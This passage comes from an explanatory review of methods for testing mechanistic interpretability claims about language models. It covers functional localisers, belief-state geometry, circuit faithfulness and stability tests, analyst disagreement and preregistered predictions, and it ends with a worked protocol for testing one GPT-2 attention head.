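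The same approach often failed for other abilities. To find units for theory of mind, which is reasoning about what other people believe, the researchers compared stories about false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs. Removing the selected units had the expected effect in only four of ten models. A localiser for demanding reasoning worked in three of ten models. The test can therefore fail, although each theory-of-mind comparison used only ten stories of each type, which may be too few to find the right units.

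The result for language is harder to interpret than the gap between 0.8 and 0.1 suggests. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) objects to setting the units to zero, which is a destructive form of ablation. If the localiser selected a few units with unusually extreme activations, removing them might severely damage the model whether or not they had anything to do with language. Random units are a weak control because few of them would have such extreme activations. A better control would be units with equally extreme activations but no preference for sentences.

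AlKhamissi and colleagues also could not show that the damage was specific to language. People with injuries to the brain's language areas can often still do arithmetic, but a language model receives every task as text, so a model that cannot process sentences fails at everything. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) uses a more demanding design to study theory of mind. It predicts that removing the selected units will harm the understanding of implied meaning but not performance on basic language tests. Across 20 models, the units were generally involved in understanding implied meaning. However, the comparison was with removing the least active units, which is a weak control because removing them is likely to do little harm.

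Neuroscientists argued about localisers long before anyone used them on language models. In 2006, Karl Friston and colleagues criticised the use of separate localisers, partly because researchers who look only inside a predefined region can miss effects elsewhere. Rebecca Saxe and colleagues replied that the location of a functional region varies slightly between people, so researchers need to find it in each person. They also argued that testing one region instead of the whole brain makes real effects easier to detect.

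Saxe's argument applies even more strongly to language models, since unit 500 in one model has no counterpart in another. Friston's concern also applies, because a localiser selects units that respond differently to two sets of inputs, and the units that produce the behaviour may respond equally to both.

The choice of units also depends on how researchers rank them. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) looked for units specific to Chinese and to English in 17 models. When it ranked units by their estimated effect on the model's predictions, removing the Chinese units hurt Chinese more than English in every model, but removing the English units did not reliably hurt English more than Chinese. When it ranked them by how active they were, the pattern reversed. A highly active unit may have little effect on the output. Researchers must also choose a cut-off, so *Different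 types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) repeats its main analysis with 0.5% and 5% of units as well as 1%. Researchers who use a localiser therefore need to fix the ranking method and the cut-off in advance, as well as the test sentences.

### Predicting a representation from the data

The boldest predictions come from theory. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models, which are random processes that move between hidden states and emit a token at each step. An observer must track how likely each hidden state is to predict the next token as well as possible.

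Take a process that emits 0, then 1, then a random bit, and repeats. An observer who joins at an unknown point gives each stage a probability of 1/3. Suppose the first token is 1. It was either the fixed 1 (probability 1/3) or a random bit that came up 1 (probability 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6). The observer should now believe, with probability 2/3, that the random bit is next, and with probability 1/3 that the fixed 0 is next. In general, the new belief *η*′ after token *x* is

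*η*′ = *ηT*⁽ˣ⁾ / (*ηT*⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

where *η* is the old list of probabilities, *T*⁽ˣ⁾ gives the chance of emitting *x* while moving from each state to each other state, and dividing by *ηT*⁽ˣ⁾**1** makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

When a process has three hidden states, a belief about its current state consists of three probabilities and can be plotted as a point in a triangle. For a process called Mess3, these points form a fractal, which the researchers could calculate without examining a network. They then fitted a linear map from the 64 activations in the transformer's final layer to the three probabilities, and the mapped activations reproduced the fractal.

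The researchers checked that the fractal was not an artifact of the map. They fitted the map on 20% of the inputs and found the same shape in the other 80%. When they shuffled which belief belonged to which input, the fitted points collapsed to the centre of the triangle. The fractal was also absent early in training. Its presence at the end was not inevitable, because someone had hand-built a transformer for another process that predicts perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly.

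That other process emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ. Here, different beliefs often lead to the same next-token prediction, so the researchers could test whether the network tracked beliefs or only predictions. Distances between its representations matched distances between beliefs much better (*R*² = 0.95) than they matched distances between next-token predictions (*R*² = 0.31). But the geometry didn't appear in the final layer or any other single layer, only in the combined activations from all the layers. The theory allows for this but doesn't specify the location in advance, and the researchers chose one after looking.

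They also did not test whether the transformer uses these beliefs. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, investigated how a one-layer transformer computes them. They found a second fractal, between the attention heads and the MLP, that the original theory had not predicted. They explained it by adapting the theory to attention, which has to add up separate contributions from each earlier token. The adapted theory predicts that attention weight should shrink by a factor of 1 − 3*x* with each step back, where *x* is a setting of the process that generates the data. For *x* = 0.15 the factor is 0.55, and the trained network's attention matched it closely. They explained the second fractal only after finding it, but they did not fit the 0.55 to the attention weights.

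In *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026), Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues derived two rival predictions before testing either. They trained a transformer on data from five independent processes, each with a three-dimensional hidden state, combined so that the network received a single token at each step. A network that tracked all the combinations together would need 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while one that tracked each process separately would need 5 × 2 = 10. They then counted how many dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the activations. By this measure, the joint representation would need 135 dimensions and the separate one 10. The trained transformer used 11. This test is harder to pass by accident than one that relies on a fitted map, because it only requires counting dimensions.

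The bias toward separate representations persisted even when it made predictions worse. The researchers randomly replaced some tokens, which made beliefs about the five processes depend on one another. The networks still compressed their activations to about ten dimensions early in training, and expanded them later if the noise was strong enough. A theory of the best possible predictor would not predict this early compression. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) points out that such a theory also does not determine how a network will treat sequences unlike those it trained on.

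Ordinary text is a much harder case because nobody knows its hidden states, so Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, could predict only a general shape. He searched Gemma-2-9B, a language model from Google, for groups of features whose activity filled a triangle or a tetrahedron, and interpreted the corners afterwards. If a group encodes a mixture of possibilities, a point's position in the shape should predict the next token better than any single feature. Five of 13 groups passed this test on at least one of two samples, and none of three randomly assembled groups did.

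Three random groups make a very small control. If random groups passed as often as the real ones, all three would still fail (8/13)³ ≈ 23% of the time. When Levinson pushed the model's activations towards a chosen corner, the random groups scored between 0.15 and 0.36, and most of the real ones fell in the same range. Only one group, which seems to track whether the text is in the first, second or third person, both passed the prediction test and scored higher than every random group. Levinson describes the evidence as preliminary. In small transformers there was an exact prediction to test, but in a real language model the analysis searches through candidates.

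### Variables named before the search

The other half of MIB tests ordinary language models on algorithms that researchers wrote down beforehand. For multiple-choice questions, Mueller and colleagues propose that a model works out the position of the right answer and then looks up its letter. A method has to use training examples to find where the model stores the position and where it stores the letter, and is then scored by IIA on separate test examples.

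The researchers choose pairs of inputs that separate two variables, the position of the right answer and its letter. Suppose the right answer to one question is the fourth option, labelled D, and the right answer to another is the second option, labelled X. Copying the position from the second question into the first should make the model answer B, the label of the first question's second option, while copying the letter should make it answer X. The researchers leave out examples that the model gets wrong.

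The table gives the average IIA over all layers, with the best layer in brackets. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns directions for the variable. The next two methods select individual neurons or sparse autoencoder features, and the last swaps the whole activation vector.

| Variable and model | DAS | Neurons | Autoencoder features | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer letter, Gemma-2 2B | 95 (100) | 89 (100) | 76 (89) | 62 (100) |
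| Answer position, Gemma-2 2B | 79 (96) | 56 (76) | 48 (57) | 43 (69) |
| Carried 1 in addition, Llama-3.1 8B | 52 (66) | 52 (64) | 41 (60) | 35 (46) |
| Carried 1 in addition, Gemma-2 2B | 31 (37) | 33 (45) | 32 (46) | 30 (36) |

The perfect scores for the answer letter are weak evidence for any particular component, because swapping everything in the best layer also scores 100. The scores for the answer position are more informative, because DAS reached 96 in the best layer, while swapping the whole vector reached 69. DAS had therefore isolated something that swapping the whole vector could not.

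An analysis can fail to find a variable that was named in advance, as happened with the carried 1 in addition. People add 17 and 25 by carrying a 1 from the units to the tens. If a model does the same, replacing its carried 1 with a 0 from another sum should change its answer from 42 to 32. In Gemma-2, no method did much better than chance at finding the carried 1, and the results for Llama-3.1 were only slightly better. The models may add without carrying, or they may store the carried 1 in a non-linear form that these methods cannot find. Writing down the algorithm first made the failure visible, but it did not show which explanation is right.

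## Tests for components found afterwards

After finding a component, a researcher can still test it on results she didn't use to find it, as long as her claim is specific enough that those results could contradict it. The most direct test is to use the component to predict what the model will do on new inputs.

### Predicting a model's mistakes

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tried to predict when a language model would answer wrongly. They worked mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and five tasks. For each task, they took an algorithm from earlier research and used DAS on prompts the model usually answered correctly to find directions for the algorithm's variables. For the IOI task, the variable is whether the correct name comes first or second in the sentence.

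The researchers' best method, counterfactual simulation, starts by running the model on an unfamiliar prompt and noting its answer. They then copy the activations that should encode the position from that run into runs on several familiar prompts. If those runs switch to the name in the position that the answer implies, the model probably used its normal method on the unfamiliar prompt, so the researchers predict that its answer was right. If the copied activations have no consistent effect, they predict that it was wrong.

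To create unfamiliar prompts, they changed details that should not matter, such as the currency sign in a question about prices. They deliberately chose changes that made the model less accurate. They compared counterfactual simulation with the model's confidence in its answer and with a probe trained to recognise right answers from the activations at the prompt's last token. The table gives each method's AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones, where guessing would score 0.5.

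| Task and change | Model's accuracy, before and after | Confidence (best version) | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a price within a range? Lira sign instead of dollar sign | 96%, 91% | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| IOI, with names from another language | 98%, 83% | 0.77 | 0.61 | over 0.99 |
| Recalling facts, with different worked examples in the prompt | 90%, 78% | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
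| Multiple-choice exam, with distracting text | 65%, 55% | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Following an instruction, with the prompt reworded | 97%, 92% | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of ten such settings, though its lead in the last row is smaller than the uncertainty in its score. The probe for the price task did little better than guessing once the currency changed, and its score of 0.96 on ordinary prompts had given no sign of this.

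These results make it unlikely that Huang and colleagues found their variables by luck. The map also probably didn't just memorise its training inputs, since it still worked on names from another language. Prediction can also separate candidates that score equally well on other tests. Some directions in early layers had a high IIA but predicted the model's mistakes poorly, perhaps because the model computes them easily whether or not its final answer is correct. Geiger and colleagues recommended studying generalisation and prediction for a similar reason, to choose between maps that all fit the original task.

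However, the experiment did not compare the proposed algorithm with any other algorithm, so it does not show that this one predicts mistakes better than another would. The method also requires some knowledge of how the model solves the task. For the exam, the researchers knew little beyond the multiple-choice format, and on ordinary exam questions the model's confidence predicted mistakes slightly better than the method did (0.81 against 0.79).

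### Comparing a circuit with an ideal and with chance

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) sets out what an ideal circuit would do and tests six published circuits against that standard. Two came from models compiled with Tracr, so their programmers had specified them, while researchers had found the other four by analysis. Of those four, the IOI and greater-than circuits are in GPT-2 small, and the induction and docstring circuits are in smaller transformers. The greater-than task is to complete a range of years with a later year, and the docstring task is to predict the next variable name in a Python function's documentation.

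| Test | What an ideal circuit does | Compiled (both) | Induction | Docstring | IOI | Greater-than |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Beats the full model on about half the prompts and loses on the rest | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Independence | Leaves nothing behind when removed, so the remaining model's scores are unrelated to the full model's | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
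| Minimality | Contains no unnecessary edges | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |

For the minimality test, the researchers needed to know how much difference an unnecessary edge makes. They added a random path to the circuit, removed one of the path's edges, measured the change, and repeated this 1,000 to 10,000 times. An edge of the original circuit counted as unnecessary if removing it made no more difference than removing an edge from a random path, with a Bonferroni correction for the number of edges tested. The researchers could remove about 20% of the IOI circuit's edges, and half of the greater-than circuit's, with little loss of faithfulness.

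The failures show that a standard can be demanding even when researchers apply it to components they have already found. But the ideal may be too strict for trained networks, which have no programmer to keep their parts separate. A circuit can also pass the equivalence and independence tests because the tests use too few prompts to reveal a problem, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often that happens.

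They also used a gentler test, which compared each circuit with 100 random ones. To pass, a circuit had to be more faithful than at least 96 of them, which is significant evidence that it is more faithful than at least 90% of random circuits. The IOI and greater-than circuits passed even when the random circuits were 90% as large as the whole model. Most random subgraphs are therefore less faithful than these circuits, but the comparison does not correct for the search that produced the published circuits.

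Removing a circuit gave less reliable results. Replacing the activations of the IOI or greater-than circuit with those from corrupted prompts did more damage than replacing the activations of the entire model. Setting the activations to zero did not have this effect. A large drop in performance can therefore come partly from the replacement activations, so it does not by itself establish that a circuit is responsible.

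### Repeating the search

If a circuit is a property of the model, a search on slightly different prompts should find roughly the same one. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested this on three tasks and three models (GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B). They scored the edges using fast approximations to activation patching.

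One of their methods was the bootstrap. They drew prompts at random from the original set, with replacement, to make a new set of the same size, so some prompts appeared several times and others not at all. They repeated the search on 100 such sets and measured the overlap between each pair of circuits, which is the number of edges in both divided by the number in either. The average was 0.56, which means that two circuits of 100 edges each would share about 72. The overlap was about 0.8 when they used new datasets of the same type or paraphrased the prompts.

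Some of this variation comes from the model. When Méloux and colleagues measured the exact effect of each edge in GPT-2 small, the effect's standard deviation across prompts was often about half its average. With the fast approximation, it often exceeded the average. Researchers could therefore reduce part of the instability by using more prompts or a better estimate.

Changing the search settings made a bigger difference. On the greater-than task in the instruction-tuned Llama model, one version of the search returned a circuit of 28 edges and another returned one of ten, with only three edges in common. Each circuit gave a different answer from the full model on about a fifth of the prompts. The IOI circuits in the same model, which had 3 to 12 edges, also differed. But they are a poor example, because they gave a different answer from the full model on at least 69% of prompts and so should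 not have been credited with the behaviour.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that researchers call a circuit stable only if its average overlap under the bootstrap is above 0.8. This test would detect many findings that depend on the choice of prompts, but not a component that always comes first for a trivial reason. Instability also doesn't prove that several explanations fit equally well, since it can come from noise.

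Low overlap between circuits can also exaggerate disagreement about the mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that circuits for copying random words differed in their edges but worked equally well on one another's prompts. They found the same pattern for subject-verb agreement. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to copy a word from the prompt after one cue and recall a memorised answer after another. Ablations showed that six of these models used different components for the two rules, and the tests then found that the circuits differed in function as well as in edges. In the experiment with random words, though, the tests would often have missed an advantage smaller than about one to three percentage points.

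Even when a circuit is fixed, researchers can reach different conclusions about it depending on how they measure it. Miller and colleagues showed that the IOI circuit's faithfulness score depends on whether researchers average before or after dividing. Suppose the full model separates the two names by 4 on one prompt and by 1 on another, while the circuit separates them by 2 on both. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's average gives 2 / 2.5 = 80%. Dividing prompt by prompt gives 50% and 200%, which average to 125%. Wang and colleagues used the first method to get their 87%, and the second method gives the IOI circuit a substantially higher score. The circuit also scored higher on prompts in which the repeated name came first.

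The correct circuit can depend on the type of ablation. Miller and colleagues studied a compiled model that outputs the proportion of tokens so far that are the letter x. One of its connections carries only the tokens' positions, which are the same for every input. This connection belongs in the circuit if the ablation sets its activations to zero, which destroys the positions, but not if the ablation replaces them with activations from another input, which changes nothing. Three search algorithms had seemed to make mistakes on this model, but they recovered the circuit perfectly once the researchers defined the correct circuit using the same type of ablation as the search.

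### Whether two analysts would agree

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* describes two peer-reviewed studies that gave conflicting explanations of the same mechanism. A third study concluded that both explanations were partly right but could not be compared directly because the two studies had used different methods.

In *Explanation Multiplicity* (August 2026), Mahale measured how often this kind of conflict would arise if analysts used the same software to study the same task (IOI) in the same model (GPT-2 small) but chose different reasonable settings. The settings covered the search objective, the ablation, the corrupted prompts, the metric, the size threshold, the wording of the prompts and the random seed. Every option came from a published implementation, and Mahale registered the analysis before running it.

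There were 15,840 combinations. In 8,279 of them, no circuit met the threshold, which left 7,561. A fixed program converted each circuit into a short statement about whether the behaviour depended mainly on early, middle or late layers, and whether it involved few or many components. Mahale modelled these statements on the technical documentation that the EU's AI Act requires. The flip rate is the chance that two randomly chosen combinations give different statements:

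*F* = 1 − Σ *n_c*(*n_c* − 1) / (*N*(*N* − 1))

Here *n_c* is the number of combinations that gave statement *c*, and *N* is the total number of combinations. The flip rate was 73.2%. The most common statement, which credited many components in the early layers, came from 41% of the combinations. The next most common, at 28%, credited a few components in the late layers. The metric was the most influential setting, but requiring everyone to use the same one reduced the flip rate only to 59%.

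Much of the disagreement was about how large the circuit should be. The flip rate between circuits of the same size was 27%, compared with 42% for random circuits, so the searches had found something about the model. But how the two rates compared varied greatly with circuit size.

| Edges in the circuit | Flip rate, circuits from the search | Flip rate, random circuits |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45% | 73% |
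| 100 | 58% | 66% |
| 1,000 | 51% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 0% | 0% |

A random selection of 1,000 edges touches every component in the model, so it always produces the same statement. Random circuits of that size therefore agree perfectly, even though they contain no information about the task. The same is true of the searched circuits with 10,000 edges, so their agreement is no evidence that any of them is right.

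The 73% figure probably overstates how much careful analysts would disagree. About a third of the statements came from circuits with only ten edges. The circuits' accuracy rose with their size, from 51%, about the same as guessing, to 95%. An analyst who checked that a circuit could do the task before crediting it would have discarded many of the smallest ones.

Mahale also tested whether different circuits succeeded on the same prompts, which might have shown that they were versions of one mechanism, as Bayat Makou and colleagues found for copying. Two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60% of prompts, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.015, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance given the circuits' accuracies and 1 is perfect agreement. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable. This is reasonable for the collection as a whole, but it does not show that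 the accurate circuits use different mechanisms. Circuits that guess will not make the same mistakes, and two circuits that are each 95% accurate must agree on at least 90% of prompts, even if they fail on different ones.

Under Mahale's proposed standard, an analyst could rely on a claim only if at least 80% of the reasonable combinations of settings produced it, or 95% under the strictest version. This would answer the charge that the analyst had picked convenient settings, but it would not protect against an error common to all the settings. The study covers one model and one task. Mahale has registered a replication on Pythia-160M but has not yet run it.

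### Registered predictions that failed

Registering a prediction prevents a researcher from adjusting it to fit the result. Li and Sreedhar (2026) registered predictions throughout *Natural Ungrokking*, a study of why small language models lose grammatical rules during training. One model learned to continue "Sue cried because" with "she" rather than "he". It got 94% of such test items right after 925 training steps but almost none after 3,500, although the training text still contained examples of the rule.

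They predicted that a rule's survival would depend on how often the training text supported it. They also tracked an internal margin, the log-probability of "she" minus that of "he", on a separate set of prompts. Before looking at the relevant data, they set the criteria for success and for not counting a result. Of 42 predictions, 22 passed, 12 failed and 8 could not be scored.

One successful prediction was that changing "she" to "he" after girls' names in the training text would destroy the rule. The rule disappeared in all three runs with the full change, and the average margin fell from +3.68 to −2.99. Another prediction was that adding supporting sentences to a corpus where the rule normally collapsed would restore it. This failed in every run, even with three times as much support as in a corpus where the rule survived.

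One possible explanation for this was that some of the added sentences came too late in training. Li and Sreedhar tested it with another registered prediction, moving all the added sentences to before the usual point of collapse. The rule still did not survive in any of the three runs. Reducing the support was enough to destroy the rule, but increasing it was not enough to bring it back, so they had to restrict their causal claim. Their theory of exactly how much support a rule needs also failed both of its registered tests.

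A moderate change to the pronouns destroyed the rule, as predicted, but it also damaged unrelated grammatical abilities in two of three runs. The researchers had decided beforehand that such damage would void the result, so they did not count it as a success.

They did not register their only attribution to a component, and they call the analysis behind it exploratory. In the models that kept the rule, one attention head in the last layer accounted for 75–90% of the margin, and ablating it eliminated the margin. Each layer had only two heads, so it is not very surprising that one accounted for most of the margin. They have trained 18 more models that they have not examined, and a prediction about the last layer's heads in those models would be a fair test of the attribution.

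In *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?*, Richards (2026) registered a prediction that, in Gemma 2 2B, planes formed by two active sparse autoencoder features would have more holonomy than planes formed by one active and one inactive feature. Holonomy is, roughly, how much a small patch of a space twists. A researcher can measure it by carrying a set of axes around a loop and checking how far they have rotated. Richards found less holonomy in the planes formed by two active features.

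Before the analysis, he had set a threshold, the smallest difference he would consider meaningful, and defined four verdicts. The prediction would be corroborated if the whole confidence interval lay above the threshold, falsified if it all lay below, inconclusive if it included the threshold, and undefined if the data did not allow a fair comparison. The main prediction was falsified. A second prediction, about the order of three types of plane, was undefined because the planes did not overlap enough in another property that might have affected the result.

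Registration does not make a trivial standard harder to meet or rule out other explanations that make the same prediction. Richards fixed every step in advance and still could not explain why the active features had less holonomy.

### Testing one attention head

These methods can be combined into a test of a single head. Suppose a researcher scans GPT-2 small on one set of IOI prompts and decides that head 9.9 moves the right name to the output. The pass marks below are only an illustration. Before making any new measurements, she takes these steps:

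1. She records the head as 9.9 and does not scan for a better one later.
2. She writes down its role and the range of the claim. At the end of a sentence about two people, the head attends to the name that occurs once and raises that name's score, whichever name came first.
3. She fixes the measurement. She will patch only the head's direct route to the output, because backup heads can hide the effect of removing it altogether. She also chooses the corrupted prompts and the formula for averaging.
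4. She asks a colleague who has not seen the scan to write 20 new templates, and fills them with names that did not appear in the search. Each template has equal numbers of prompts with the repeated name first and second.
5. She sets the pass mark. A template counts as a success if patching the head lowers the average logit difference by at least half as much as it did in the search. The head must succeed on at least 15 of the 20.
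6. She decides when the result will not count. If the model itself gets fewer than 90% of a template's prompts right, she replaces the template before patching anything.
7. She runs the test once and reports the result, whatever it is.

She asks for half the original effect because she chose the head partly for its high score, which noise may have inflated. She counts templates because hundreds of prompts with the same wording are not independent evidence about other wordings. If a useless head is equally likely to raise or lower the logit difference on each template, its chance of reaching 15 successes is

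Σ C(20, *k*) / 2²⁰ for *k* from 15 to 20 ≈ 0.021

or about 2%. A head that works on 90% of possible templates would pass about 99% of the time, and one that works on 70% would pass about 42% of the time. If she wants to credit heads of the second kind, she needs more templates or a lower pass mark.

She can also prepare two other sets, one with new names in the old templates and one with old names in the new templates, to make the cause of a failure easier to find. If the head fails only when the names change, the search probably depended on particular names. Both changes are worth testing because Huang and colleagues found that Llama's accuracy on IOI fell from 98% to 83% with names from another language and to 71% with reworded templates.

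So far she has tested whether the head matters, but not whether it copies names. To test for copying, she could take the head's output from a sentence whose right answer is "Anna" and patch it, along the direct route, into a sentence about Mary and John. If the head copies names, the score for "Anna" should rise, even though Anna is not in the second sentence. If the head only signals that the first name is correct, the score for the first name in the second sentence should rise instead. She writes down both predictions and a minimum effect size before running the test.

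If the head works on only 12 of the 20 templates, she may notice that the failures all involve long sentences and restrict her claim to short ones. The restricted claim may be true, but she found it by looking at these results, so she needs new templates to test it. She also has to report the first attempt, because repeated attempts make a false pass more likely. If each attempt has a 2% chance of passing a useless head, five attempts have about a 10% chance of passing at least one.

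A clear pass does not show that head 9.9 is the only component responsible. Heads 9.6 and 10.0 had the same role in the original study and might also pass. She can check by running the same test on the other 143 heads, correcting for the number of tests. If several pass, she can credit each with part of the effect, but she cannot claim that head 9.9 produces the behaviour alone.

To apply the same test to a direction found with DAS, she would also have to freeze the alignment map and run a null comparison on a network with random weights.
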